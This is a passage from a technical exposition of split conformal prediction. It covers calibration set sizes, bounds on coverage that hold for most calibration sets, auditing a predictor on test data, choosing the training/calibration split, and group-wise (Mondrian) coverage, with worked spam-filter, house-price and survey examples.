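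Marques assumes only exchangeable data, while Angelopoulos and colleagues restrict their result on training-conditional coverage to i.i.d. data. They explain that the result requires the quantiles of the calibration scores to approach the true quantiles as $n$ grows, which exchangeability alone does not ensure.

An extreme case is a library of $n+1$ molecules, from which a chemist draws $n$ at random for calibration. The draws are exchangeable, but the calibration set determines which molecule remains. The probability of covering that molecule given the calibration data is therefore either 0 or 1, and the chance of drawing a calibration set for which it is 0 stays close to $\alpha$ however large the library is.

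The Beta-Binomial result still holds because it concerns the share covered in a batch, which depends only on how the scores rank. If the library has 2,000 molecules and the chemist calibrates on 1,000 of them, the share covered among the other 1,000 follows that distribution exactly, provided no scores are tied. In the extreme case of a batch with one molecule, the share covered can only be 0 or 1.

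The Beta limit requires an infinite exchangeable sequence, and it is the coverage under the one distribution from which, by de Finetti's theorem, the whole sequence is drawn. If some sensors are noisier than others and a user calibrates on readings from one of them, the Beta distribution describes coverage on later readings from that sensor, but not on readings from the next one.

### Why full conformal prediction has no such guarantee

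Even for i.i.d. data, the guarantee depends on splitting, which makes the calibration scores i.i.d. once the model is fixed. In full conformal prediction, every score depends on all the examples, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the errors can then all fall on a few unlucky data sets.

One construction assigns each object a whole number and uses a score that is always 0 or 1. For the new example, the score depends only on the sum of the labelled objects' numbers, so the labelled data determine whether it is 1. The score is 1 for about a fraction $\alpha$ of data sets, and on nearly all of these the predictor misses every new label. On the rest it misses none. Marginal coverage is still about $1-\alpha$, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ about one user in ten gets a predictor that is always wrong. The construction works for any distribution in which no single object has positive probability.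 Nobody would choose such a score in practice, and Angelopoulos and colleagues expect ordinary scores to behave well often. However, no general theorem can guarantee that they will.

### How many calibration examples are enough

Marques uses the Beta limit to find the smallest calibration set that keeps long-run coverage within a chosen distance of the target with a chosen probability. These are some of the results for a probability of 95%.

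| Target coverage | Within 5 points | Within 1 point | Within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 241 | 6,142 | 24,581 |
| 90% | 128 | 3,448 | 13,821 |
| 95% | 29 | 1,806 | 7,278 |

For distances much smaller than $\alpha$, the normal approximation gives nearly the same sizes. The user needs about $\alpha(1-\alpha)(1.96/\epsilon)^2$ examples to stay within $\epsilon$ of the target, which is 3,457 for the middle entry. Higher targets need fewer examples for the same distance because coverage varies less near 100%. But a distance of five points matters much more at a 95% target, where it allows the error rate to double.

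These sizes are the smallest that qualify, and rounding can make a slightly larger set fail. At $\alpha = 0.1$, both 128 and 129 examples give $k = 117$. With 128, average coverage is 90.7% and the assurance is just over 95%. With 129, average coverage falls to exactly 90% and the assurance to 94.8%. It is sensible to treat the table as a guide and add a few per cent to its sizes.

Common advice on calibration set size is consistent with a tolerance of a few percentage points. MAPIE recommends at least 200 examples, which gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points at 90% coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* uses 500 as its example, which gives 1.3 points.

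### A limit that holds for most calibration sets

Someone responsible for a single predictor usually wants a limit on its error rate that fails only with some small probability $\delta$. Vovk proved in 2012 that, for i.i.d. data and with probability at least $1-\delta$ over calibration sets, the long-run error rate is at most

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives a short version of the proof. Let $\gamma$ be the square root in Vovk's formula, and assume the scores are continuous. Let $s^*$ be the score that a new example exceeds with probability exactly $\alpha + \gamma$. The error rate is above $\alpha + \gamma$ only if the threshold is below $s^*$. In that case, at most $\alpha n$ calibration scores exceed $s^*$, although the expected number is $(\alpha+\gamma)n$. Hoeffding's inequality,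 which limits how far an average of independent bounded variables strays from its mean, bounds the probability of this shortfall by $e^{-2n\gamma^2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\gamma$ gives Vovk's formula.

For $n = 1{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula limits the error rate to 13.9%. The exact Beta distribution gives 11.6%, so the formula more than doubles the allowance above 10%. The reason is that Hoeffding's inequality treats every proportion as if it varied as much as one near 50%. This costs most when $\alpha$ is small. Vovk noted a second bound that is tighter for small $\alpha$, and Duchi proved one that takes the variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ into account:

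$$\alpha + \frac{4L}{3n} + \sqrt{\Big(\frac{4L}{3n}\Big)^2 + \frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)L}{n}}, \qquad L = \ln(1/\delta).$$

The table compares all four limits on the error rate for 1,000 calibration examples and 95% assurance.

| Limit | α = 10% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Vovk's simple bound | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| Vovk's bound for small α | 13.0% | 2.4% |
| Duchi's bound | 12.8% | 2.3% |
| Exact Beta distribution | 11.6% | 1.6% |

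Statistical software can compute the last row directly, so Duchi's bound is more useful for theory than for setting a threshold. It shows that the deviation is of order $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$, and Duchi points out that nobody could even estimate a predictor's coverage from $n$ examples more accurately than that. Duchi also gives two-sided versions, which limit how far coverage can exceed the target when there are no ties. This limit matters for efficiency because excess coverage means larger prediction sets than the target requires.

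All these limits require the user to fix $\alpha$ before looking at the calibration scores. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, criticize an earlier paper for setting $\alpha$ from the number of failures observed in the same sample. A user who wants to try several values needs a limit that holds for all thresholds at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Duchi uses in another proof, gives such a limit. For $n = 1{,}000$ and 95% assurance, the true error rate at every threshold is within 4.3 points of the share of calibration scores above that threshold. The user can then choose $\alpha$ freely, but must allow for 4.3 points instead of 1.6.

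### Lowering α for a stronger assurance

To be 95% sure that coverage is at least 90%, the user can run the ordinary procedure with a smaller $\alpha$. Vovk's recipe subtracts the square root from the intended error rate, which gives $\alpha = 0.061$ for $n = 1{,}000$. The threshold is then the 940th smallest score instead of the 901st, and average coverage rises to 93.9%.

The exact calculation is less wasteful. The user looks for the smallest $k$ for which $\text{Beta}(k, n+1-k)$ falls below 0.9 with probability at most 0.05. Equivalently, at least $k$ of $n$ independent trials must succeed with probability at most 0.05 when each succeeds with probability 0.9:

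$$\sum_{j=k}^{1000} \binom{1000}{j}\, 0.9^j\, 0.1^{1000-j} \le 0.05.$$

The answer is $k = 916$, which corresponds to running the procedure at $\alpha = 0.085$. Average coverage is then 91.5%, which is 1.5 points higher than without the stronger assurance. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) calls this calculation the Small-Sample Beta Correction and recommends it for predictors that will stay in use unchanged.

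Requiring 95% assurance also raises the minimum calibration size. The largest calibration score is the highest finite threshold available, and its coverage is below $1-\alpha$ with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. For 95% assurance, that probability must be at most 0.05, which takes 29 examples for 90% coverage, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. Marginal coverage needs only 9, 19 and 99 examples at those levels. Vovk's recipe needs more than 150 examples even for 90% coverage, because with fewer it subtracts more from the error rate than the error rate itself.

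The two guarantees differ most when the calibration set is small. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, describe engineers who replace slow aircraft simulations with fast learned models and want a separate error estimate for each region of the aircraft. The data are expensive and some regions have few examples, so a guarantee that averages over calibration sets gives little assurance about the one predictor the engineers will use. The paper proposes a guarantee for that single predictor, with software that works alongside common conformal libraries. The proposed guarantee converges to the standard one as the calibration set grows.

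### The same result in classical statistics

Most of this theory is older than conformal prediction. In the 1940s, statisticians studying tolerance regions used the term "statistically equivalent blocks" for the $n+1$ intervals into which $n$ numbers divide the line. Vovk cites a 1947 paper by John Tukey for the result that, if a region leaves out $\alpha(n+1)$ of these blocks, its coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ and $\alpha(n+1)$. Tukey and others soon removed the assumption that the distribution is continuous.

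Inductive conformal prediction keeps the $k$ lowest blocks of calibration scores. With 1,000 calibration examples, the ordinary threshold gives a tolerance region that contains at least 90% of new scores on average, and the 916th smallest score gives one that contains at least 90% with 95% assurance. The question of how many calibration examples to use dates back at least to Wilks's 1941 paper, *Determination of sample sizes for setting tolerance limits*.

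A region that satisfies either guarantee also satisfies the other at some weaker level. Hulsman shows that a region with coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in a share $1-\delta$ of cases has marginal coverage of at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$. For 90% coverage with 95% assurance, this bound is 85.5%, far below the exact figure of 91.5% for a split.

### Auditing a predictor with a test set

Suppose a user calibrates a predictor with 999 examples at $\alpha = 0.1$, then tests it on 1,000 new labelled examples and finds that 88.2% of the prediction sets contain the true label. Is the shortfall from the 90% target a sign that something is wrong?

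With $n = 999$ and $t = 1{,}000$, the Beta-Binomial distribution has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000} \cdot \frac{2000}{1001}} \approx 0.0134,$$

or about 1.3 points. About half of the variance comes from the calibration set and half from the test set. About one correctly calibrated predictor in ten would score 88.2% or lower, so the result is no sign of a fault. A user who forgot about the calibration set and treated the errors as 1,000 independent events with probability 10% would calculate a standard deviation of 0.95 points. The chance of so low a result would then appear to be about 3.5%, and the user might start looking for a bug that does not exist.

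About 95% of sound predictors have coverage between 87.3% and 92.5% in this test. A sound predictor has coverage of 86.6% or lower about 1% of the time, so a result that low is worth investigating. Coverage of 85.5% or lower occurs about one time in a thousand, and the likely explanation is a coding error, calibration examples that leaked into training, or test data that differ from the calibration data. Coverage well above 92.5% is also worth investigating, though tied scores can be a harmless cause. With only 100 test examples, the standard deviation is 3.1 points, so a small test set can reveal only large faults.

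Vovk's experiment on 4,601 emails shows the variation in real data. He ran the procedure on eight random permutations of the data, each time with 999 calibration emails, 1,000 test emails and a target error rate of 5%. The observed error rates were 4.1%, 6.9%, 4.6%, 5.4%, 5.3%, 6.1%, 7.7% and 5.9%. The theoretical standard deviation is just under one percentage point, so most of these rates are unremarkable. The 7.7% is high, but even if the method works correctly, there is about a one in twenty chance that eight runs will include a rate at least that high. The average of 5.75% is also somewhat high, and Vovk remarks that other permutations usually gave fewer errors.

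Repeated shuffling is a good way to test the code. If the user keeps the trained model fixed, pools the 1,999 calibration and test examples, and re-splits them at random 100 times, the average coverage should be within about 0.3 points of 90%. But this check cannot show whether future data will differ from the pool.

A sound procedure can still produce a predictor with coverage below its target, and the test set can also measure this. Once the predictor is fixed, its errors on i.i.d. test examples are independent, so ordinary binomial methods apply. For 882 successes in 1,000, the exact 95% interval for the predictor's long-run coverage is 86.0% to 90.1%. The method's guarantee still holds, but this predictor probably covers somewhat less than 90% of new labels. If that matters, the user should have asked for the stronger assurance at the start.

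Measuring a fixed predictor in this way is known as the *holdout method*, and Dietrich and colleagues compare it with conformal calibration. The holdout method counts the failures of existing prediction sets and calculates an upper limit on their error rate, while conformal calibration adjusts the sets to meet a chosen error rate. For 118 failures in 1,000, the holdout method gives a limit of 13.6% with 95% assurance. Dietrich and colleagues also derive a conformal guarantee that holds for every possible number of failures at once, by dividing the permitted 5% among all 1,001 possible counts. This guarantee would give a limit of 16.2% for the same 118 failures, so the holdout method is the better choice for a user who already has a fixed predictor and only wants to know its error rate.

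Besides coverage, an audit can measure how often a predictor gives a single label and how often that label is wrong. Zwart points out that two predictors with the same coverage can differ in both. With two classes, there are four possible prediction sets and two possible true labels, so eight counts from the test set are enough to calculate all these rates. The exact binomial intervals apply only if the user chose the rates and fixed the predictor in advance. If the user compares twenty settings on the test set and keeps the best, its measured rates will look better than its future ones.

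## Dividing the data between training and calibration

Moving labelled examples from calibration to training usually makes the model more accurate, which makes the prediction sets smaller. It also makes the threshold more variable, so the coverage of the predictor in use can be further from its target. The marginal guarantee holds for any ratio the user fixes in advance, and the threshold is finite as long as the calibration set size $n$ reaches the minimum.

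### Customary ratios

Researchers often split the data in half. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, argue that nobody has justified this convention as a way to get short intervals. Vovk split the data for his email experiment into 2,602 training, 999 calibration and 1,000 test examples, following textbook advice on training, validation and test sets. He describes the ratio as approximately 4:1:1, but the counts are closer to 2.6:1:1.

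Another approach is to choose the calibration size first, regardless of the ratio. In *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints*, Corbetta, Finos and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest calibration size $n$ that keeps coverage close enough to the target. At $\alpha = 0.1$ they recommend 1,000 examples, which puts the long-run coverage between 88% and 92% for about 96% of calibration sets. They used 1,000 calibration cells and 500 training cells on one data set, and 1,000 calibration cells and 4,616 training cells on another.

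### Why 99 and 999 are good sizes

When no scores are tied, coverage with $n$ calibration examples is exactly $1-\alpha$ only when $\alpha$ is a multiple of $1/(n+1)$, as Solari and Djordjilović (2021) prove in *Multi Split Conformal Prediction*. Coverage is exact at every whole percentage with 99 calibration examples, and at every tenth of a percentage point with 999.

At other sizes, the loss from rounding matters most when the target is high. For a 99% target, 198 calibration examples give an error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, while 199 give exactly 1%.

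### How the split affects the average length

Das and colleagues work out the expected length of an interval as a function of $m$ and $n$. They assume that each label is a smooth function of the object plus independent noise, and they use the plain residual score. For symmetric noise, their result has the form

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] \approx 2q + A\,e(m) + \frac{B}{n}.$$

Here $q$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the absolute noise, so $2q$ is the length of the interval when the true function is known. The *estimation error* $e(m)$ is the model's mean squared distance from that function. The last term arises because the threshold is random. Large scores lie further apart, so a threshold a few ranks too high lengthens the interval more than a threshold a few ranks too low shortens it. The constants $A$ and $B$ depend on the noise and on $\alpha$.

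For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and 90% coverage, the formula gives an interval width of about $3.29 + 1.64\,e(m) + 3.5/n$. Rounding $k$ up can add up to $9.7/(n+1)$, so for some calibration sizes rounding widens the interval more than the randomness of the threshold does.

The length-balancing rule of Das and colleagues makes $e(m)$ and $1/n$ shrink at the same rate:

- In ordinary linear regression, $e(m)$ is of order $1/m$, so $m$ and $n$ should be of the same order.
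- In kernel regression, which predicts a weighted average of the labels of nearby objects, $e(m)$ is of order $m^{-4/(4+d)}$ with $d$ inputs. This puts $m$ at the order of $n^{1+d/4}$, so the training share should rise as the data set grows.

The best split can be uneven even when the training and calibration sets are of the same order of size. For linear regression with 2,000 examples and Gaussian inputs and noise, the formula gives the shortest intervals at a training share of about 61% with 5 inputs and 83% with 50. The exact share matters little in this case, since with 5 inputs even a 90% share lengthens the intervals by only about 0.3%.

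Balancing the two terms also gives a different split from minimizing their sum. If $e(m)$ is proportional to $m^{-\beta}$, minimizing the sum makes $n$ proportional to $m^{(1+\beta)/2}$, whereas balancing makes it proportional to $m^{\beta}$. For kernel regression with five inputs, these exponents are 0.72 and 0.44. The balancing rule therefore leaves too little data for calibration when the data set is very large.

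Das and colleagues also give a second rule, designed to give a small mean squared difference between the interval's length and the ideal length. This measure includes the length's variation from one data set to another as well as its average. The threshold makes the length vary by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, far more than its average effect on the length, which is of order $1/n$. The second rule therefore calls for many more calibration examples than the first, with $m$ of order only $\sqrt{n}$ for linear regression and $n^{1/2+d/8}$ for kernel regression.

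### Estimating the best share from subsamples

Both rules give growth rates without the constants, so Das and colleagues estimate the constant from small experiments:

1. Divide the data at random into several separate subsamples of $\ell$ examples each.
2. In each subsample, try a grid of training shares, such as 0.4, 0.5, and so on up to 0.9. For each share, fit the model, calibrate it and record the interval length.
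3. Take the share with the shortest intervals in each subsample, and average these shares to get $r_\ell$.
4. Extrapolate to all $N = m + n$ examples. If $m$ should grow like $n^b$, the training share $r$ solves

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)^b} = \Big(\frac{N}{\ell}\Big)^{b-1} \frac{r_\ell}{(1-r_\ell)^b}.$$

For linear regression $b = 1$, and the best share is the same at every size. The benefit is that all the trial fits use small samples.

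Das and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with five inputs, three noise distributions and up to 2,000 examples, repeating each setting 1,000 times. For linear regression, roughly equal parts gave the shortest intervals. For kernel regression, the best share was about 75% at 300 examples, which they used the formula to extrapolate to 91% at 2,000. For neural networks, the best share was about 60% at 100 examples, which they extrapolated to 93% at 2,000, though the figures they used give about 95%. They report that the shortest measured intervals occurred close to the predicted share in both cases.

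In a test on real data about the strength of concrete, 824 examples were available for training and calibration. Four subsamples of 206 gave an average best share of 66%, which the formula converted to 88%. This calculation used $b = 5$, a value chosen heuristically. With $b = 2$, the same subsamples would give 81%.

### What a short average interval can cost

These experiments measured length but not coverage. With 2,000 examples, a 93% training share leaves 140 for calibration, so coverage varies from one predictor to another with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. At a 90% target, about one predictor in twenty would cover less than 85.6% of new labels. On the concrete data, an 88% training share leaves 99 examples for calibration, and the standard deviation rises to 3 points.

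The table shows what the user gets in return when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a kernel model with five inputs has an estimation error of 0.2 after training on 1,860 examples. It assumes that this error grows at the theoretical rate as $m$ falls and that the model's errors are also Gaussian. The last column uses the stricter threshold that gives 95% assurance of at least 90% coverage.

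| Training share | $n$ | Standard deviation of coverage (points) | Average length, ordinary threshold | Average length, 95% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 140 | 2.5 | 3.64 | 4.22 |
| 75% | 500 | 1.3 | 3.64 | 3.91 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.9 | 3.70 | 3.88 |

With the ordinary threshold, moving 360 examples from training to calibration does almost no harm and nearly halves the variation in coverage. With 95% assurance, the 93% training share is clearly the worst of the three, because a small calibration set needs a much stricter threshold. Larger training shares would be better for a model that improves faster with more data, but the curve is often flat enough near its minimum that the user can choose the larger calibration set.

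### When the data influence the choice

Das and colleagues draw their subsamples from the same examples that the user later divides between training and calibration. The ratio therefore depends on the calibration examples but not on the new example, so the usual proof no longer applies, and they do not give another. The effect on coverage is probably tiny, because the data influence only one number, but the guarantee is no longer exact.

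The user can keep the coverage guarantee exact by searching for the split ratio using only examples that will go into the proper training set. With 2,000 examples, the user could run the search on 1,000, assign those to training, and divide the other 1,000 to reach the chosen training share. This works if that share is at least one half.

Choosing a model on the calibration set reduces coverage more, as Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024) show in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*. From 400 candidate models of protein structure, they chose the one with the narrowest intervals using 500 calibration examples. Its coverage was 88.1%, against a target of 90%. In one simulation with 100 calibration examples, coverage fell from 89% with two candidates to 80% with 1,600.

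For i.i.d. data, *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Kuchibhotla, 2021) bounds the possible loss of coverage. The bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models, but it is loose. For 400 models and 500 calibration examples, it guarantees just 80.5% coverage.

Liang and colleagues compared two remedies on the protein data. Using separate data to choose the model restored coverage to 90.2% but raised the average width from 13.56 to 14.44. Their own method applies full conformal prediction to the choice of model, repeating that choice for each candidate label. The models are already trained, so they don't need refitting. With the residual score, the prediction set is a union of equally wide intervals, one around the prediction of each model that could have been chosen. This method guarantees $1-\alpha$ coverage, and on the protein data it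 reached 89.9% with an average width of 14.18.

### Giving tuning its own data

A three-way split is the simplest way to make every choice about the model and score without using the calibration set. In *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation*, Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) fit a model on a training set, choose its settings and the score function on a tuning set, and calculate the threshold on a previously unused calibration set. They discard the provisional threshold that the tuning search also produces. The tuning set counts as part of the proper training data, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

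One experiment tested this on ImageNet-A, a collection of hard-to-classify images, with 198 classes and a target coverage of 80%. It used about 2,000 images for training, 1,000 for tuning and 2,000 for calibration, and compared 16 combinations of settings. The prediction sets contained 25.26 classes on average, compared with 26.52 for a Bayesian method that searches and calibrates on the same data. Coverage was 80.1% with recalibration and 79.1% with the provisional threshold.

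Compared with using the three-way method at fixed settings, where the average set size was 25.05, the search didn't reduce the average, although it lowered the 95th percentile of set size from 55.7 to 53.7. The comparison with the Bayesian method is less useful for judging the tuning, because that method aims for 95% assurance and so needs larger sets. On a diabetes data set with 442 patients, the average width was 1.914 for the three-way method and 1.920 for a plain split.

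Wu and colleagues also varied how they divided the 3,000 images outside the training set. Average prediction set size stayed between 24.9 and 25.3 whether they used 20% or 80% of them for tuning. But as the calibration set shrank, the standard deviation of the 95th percentile of set size across runs rose from 2.8 to 5.7. They advise enlarging the tuning set until repeated splits mostly lead to the same settings, then using the remaining images for calibration.

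A separate tuning set is often unnecessary, because cross-validation within the proper training set can guide every modeling choice without using the calibration examples. A user who does hold back a tuning set can refit the chosen model on the training and tuning examples together before calibrating.

### The luck of the split

Two people with the same data, model and split ratio can get different intervals because they shuffled the data differently. A different split changes both the fitted model and the threshold. For the plain split on the diabetes data, Wu and colleagues report that interval width had a standard deviation of 0.159 over 50 random splits, about 8% of the average width.

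Trying several splits and keeping the narrowest interval voids the coverage guarantee, for the same reason that choosing a model by its calibration errors does. Suppose ten equally good models had independent calibration sets of 99 examples each. At a 90% target, the model with the lowest threshold would cover about 85% of new examples on average. Splits of one data set share examples, so the loss of coverage is probably smaller, but the user can't tell how large it is.

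Choosing the narrowest set separately for each new object can reduce coverage much more. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei et al., 2025) constructs an extreme case in which, for every object, one predictor chosen at random returns the empty set and the others return every label. With ten predictors, each has 90% coverage, but the smallest set is always empty, so its coverage is zero. If each predictor instead returned the empty set independently with probability 10%, the smallest set would cover only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of new labels.

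A user can safely choose among $B$ splits by running each at $\alpha/B$. The probability that any of the sets misses is then at most $\alpha$, so the user can take the smallest. Hegazy and colleagues describe a less conservative method, in which the user runs an even number of splits at $\alpha/2$ and picks one set at random from the $B/2$ smallest. Each split then has at most a $2/B$ chance of selection, whatever the sets look like, so the total probability of a miss is at most $B \times (2/B) \times (\alpha/2) = \alpha$.

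### What combining splits costs

Combining prediction sets from several random splits makes the result depend less on any one split. Solari and Djordjilović build each set at error level $\alpha/2$ and keep every label that appears in more than half of the sets. The expected share of sets that miss the true label is at most $\alpha/2$, so by Markov's inequality, the probability that at least half of them miss it is at most $\alpha$. For a 90% target and Gaussian errors, each split's interval must be about 19% wider than it would be at level $\alpha$, and the minimum calibration size rises from 9 to 19.

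They tried this on 200 communities from a crime data set, using 51 splits with 99 calibration examples each. The combined intervals varied less than a single split's but were wider. With an extra assumption about how often several splits miss together, they could run every split at the full $\alpha$. The widths were then similar to a single split's and varied much less, but the assumption is not guaranteed to hold in general.

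Adding more splits does not necessarily widen a majority-vote set. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) reports an experiment in which varying the number of splits from 1 to 50 had little effect on the size of the sets. Intersecting the intervals instead requires running each of the $B$ splits at $\alpha/B$. Lei and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the intersection gets wider as $B$ grows, and they recommend a single split. Cross-conformal prediction and CV+ also reduce dependence on one shuffle and are usually the better choice if the user will fit several models anyway.

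### Choosing the sizes

For a 90% target, a user can proceed as follows:

1. Decide how far the coverage of the finished predictor may stray from 90%, and find the $n$ that achieves this. Adjust it so that $n+1$ is a multiple of 10.
2. Give the remaining examples to training, and make every choice about the model there.
3. If too few remain to fit a useful model, consider cross-validation or an exact shortcut for full conformal prediction.
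4. Otherwise, fix the random seed before looking at any intervals, and split once.

With 200 examples, ten-fold CV+ is the first option if the model is cheap to fit and its weaker guarantee is acceptable. If the user needs a single split, 101 examples for training and 99 for calibration is reasonable, and coverage then has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The dataset is too small for a separate tuning set.

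With 2,000 examples, a good default is 1,501 for training and 499 for calibration, which gives coverage a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If a shortfall in coverage would have serious consequences, 999 for calibration is better. Calibrating on as few as 139 makes sense only if the model is still improving quickly with more training data and the user can tolerate coverage several points below the target.

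With 200,000 examples, a calibration set of 9,999 reduces the standard deviation of the coverage to 0.3 percentage points and leaves 95% of the data. The user can set aside 10,000 of the remaining examples for tuning and 10,000 for a final test, and train on the other 170,001.

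## Uneven coverage across groups and inputs

A predictor can meet its overall coverage target and still miss far too often for one kind of case, because marginal coverage is an average over all new examples. Setting a separate threshold for each group fixes this for groups that the user names in advance, but no useful method can guarantee coverage at every object. Well-chosen scores can make coverage more even, and test data can show how uneven it still is.

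### What an average can hide

Suppose a predictor covers 95% of the labels in one group, which makes up 80% of cases, and only 70% in the remaining 20%. Overall coverage is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90 .$$

The predictor meets a 90% target exactly, yet 60% of its errors fall on a fifth of the cases.

Intervals of constant width can easily cover some groups too often and others too rarely. Suppose a price model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars for ordinary houses and 18,900 for unusual ones, which make up a fifth of sales. For 90% coverage overall, the margin is 19,600 dollars on either side of each prediction. This covers 95% of prices for ordinary houses but only 70% for unusual ones.

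Coverage can be even lower in smaller groups. In a group that makes up a share $w$ of cases, the error rate can be as high as $\alpha/w$, so a group that makes up a tenth of the population could have no coverage under a 90% target. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* describes a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right 95% of the time overall but always wrong for patients under 25, as long as coverage for older patients is high enough to compensate.

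What each patient would like is *object-conditional coverage*, the coverage among new examples that share the patient's own object $x$:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

### Errors on email and spam

Vovk's email experiment shows uneven coverage in real data. The average error rate was 5.75%, above the permitted 5%, with 3.64% for ordinary email and 9.06% for spam. Spam had the higher error rate in all eight runs, so a single unlucky split does not explain the gap.

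Vovk also divided the messages by how often they contained a dollar sign, a common mark of spam. The error rate was 6.70% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% for those with many. Vovk calls this somewhat counter-intuitive, because messages with few dollar signs look like ordinary email, which had a lower error rate than spam. The difference is probably because the group with few dollar signs includes spam without the usual marks, which is the hardest kind of message to classify.

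### A separate threshold for each category

*Mondrian conformal prediction* gives every category its own threshold. It is named after the painter Piet Mondrian, whose canvases are divided into rectangles. A category $g(x, y)$ can depend on the object, as with age groups, or on the label, as with email and spam. The user must define the categories without looking at the calibration data, but may use the proper training set.

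Let $n_g$ be the number of calibration examples in category $g$. The threshold $\hat q_g$ is the usual one, calculated from these examples alone, with $n_g$ in place of $n$. The prediction set is

$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x, y) \le \hat q_{g(x, y)} \,\},$$

and for every category,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid g(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) = g\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The usual ranking argument proves this within each category, because the new example and the calibration examples in its category are still exchangeable once we fix which examples belong to that category.

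Covering 90% of each group requires a margin of 16,400 dollars for ordinary houses and 31,100 dollars for unusual ones. The average margin is 19,400 dollars, slightly less than the 19,600 dollars that a single threshold requires. The average falls here because the narrower intervals for ordinary houses more than offset the wider ones for unusual houses, but evening out coverage doesn't always reduce the average width.

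With label-wise calibration, the predictor compares a new example's score for each candidate label only with the scores of calibration examples that have that label. A new message keeps the label "email" if its score as an email is not unusually large among genuine emails, and keeps "spam" if its score as spam is not unusually large among genuine spam. Vovk repeated the eight runs this way and got these average results.

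| | One threshold | One threshold per label |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, all messages | 5.75% | 5.11% |
| Errors, email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Errors, spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |
| Sets with both labels | 0.41% | 1.15% |
| Empty sets | 0.95% | 0.33% |

The error rates are now almost equal, but errors on email have risen. This is a problem for a spam filter, because losing a genuine email does more harm than letting some spam through. Using a different $\alpha$ for each label fixes this. Vovk suggests marking a message as spam only if its p-value for "email" is at most a small $\alpha$ chosen for that label, which limits the probability of losing a genuine email to $\alpha$.

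Label-wise coverage limits the error rate among patients who have a disease, but not among patients whose prediction set contains only "ill". Suppose 1% of patients are ill and the error rate is 5% for each label, with no empty sets. Then 4.95% of all patients are healthy but get the set "ill", and at most another 1% are ill and get that set. So at most 17% of the patients with that set are ill.

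### The cost in calibration examples

Each category needs enough calibration examples. At 90% coverage, a category with fewer than nine gets an infinite threshold, and in label-wise calibration a class with an infinite threshold appears in every prediction set. Vovk advises against categories much smaller than 100 examples, which means about 100,000 calibration examples for 1,000 classes. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random calibration set needs about 5,000 examples to include 100 from that group. The user can instead collect extra examples from rare groups, because the guarantee only requires exchangeability within each category.

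If groups overlap, as women and people over 60 do, the user can calibrate each group separately and give every object the largest threshold among its groups. Every group then has at least the target coverage, though some sets will be larger than necessary.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, tested the method on small groups. They used 4,591 responses to an August 2024 survey by the American pollster Pew Research Center to predict how people rated the expected impact of AI on a five-level scale from very positive to very negative. They defined 12 groups by race and education, and randomly split the respondents 100 times into 1,834 for training, 1,383 for calibration and 1,374 for testing. The target coverage was 90%, and the best of their four models was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

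With one threshold for all groups, coverage was 90.5% overall, weighted to represent the US population. Average coverage by group ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%, and the table includes the groups at both ends. The last column is for a compromise that averages each group's own threshold with the overall one, giving the group's own more weight when the group is large.

| Group | Calibration examples | One threshold | Group thresholds | Compromise |
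|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, college degree | 45 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Hispanic, college degree | 63 | 88.7% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| White, high school or less | 355 | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Asian or other, some college | 43 | 92.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |

Rafe and Das conclude that group thresholds made coverage more uneven. Their main measure, the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups in each split, averaged over the splits, rose from 13.5 to 14.7 points. The average prediction set also grew, from 3.24 to 3.28 labels.

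However, this measure is very noisy because some groups have only about 30 test respondents per split. In simple random samples of these sizes, 12 groups with identical 90% coverage would show a gap of about 12 points by chance. Averages over all 100 splits are less noisy. With group thresholds, the range of average coverage across the 12 groups shrank from 5.6 to 3.8 points, and the lowest average rose from 86.7% to 89.7%.

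The survey is also weak evidence about these groups in the wider population. The lowest figure comes from only 151 respondents, and its 3.3-point shortfall is little more than one standard error.

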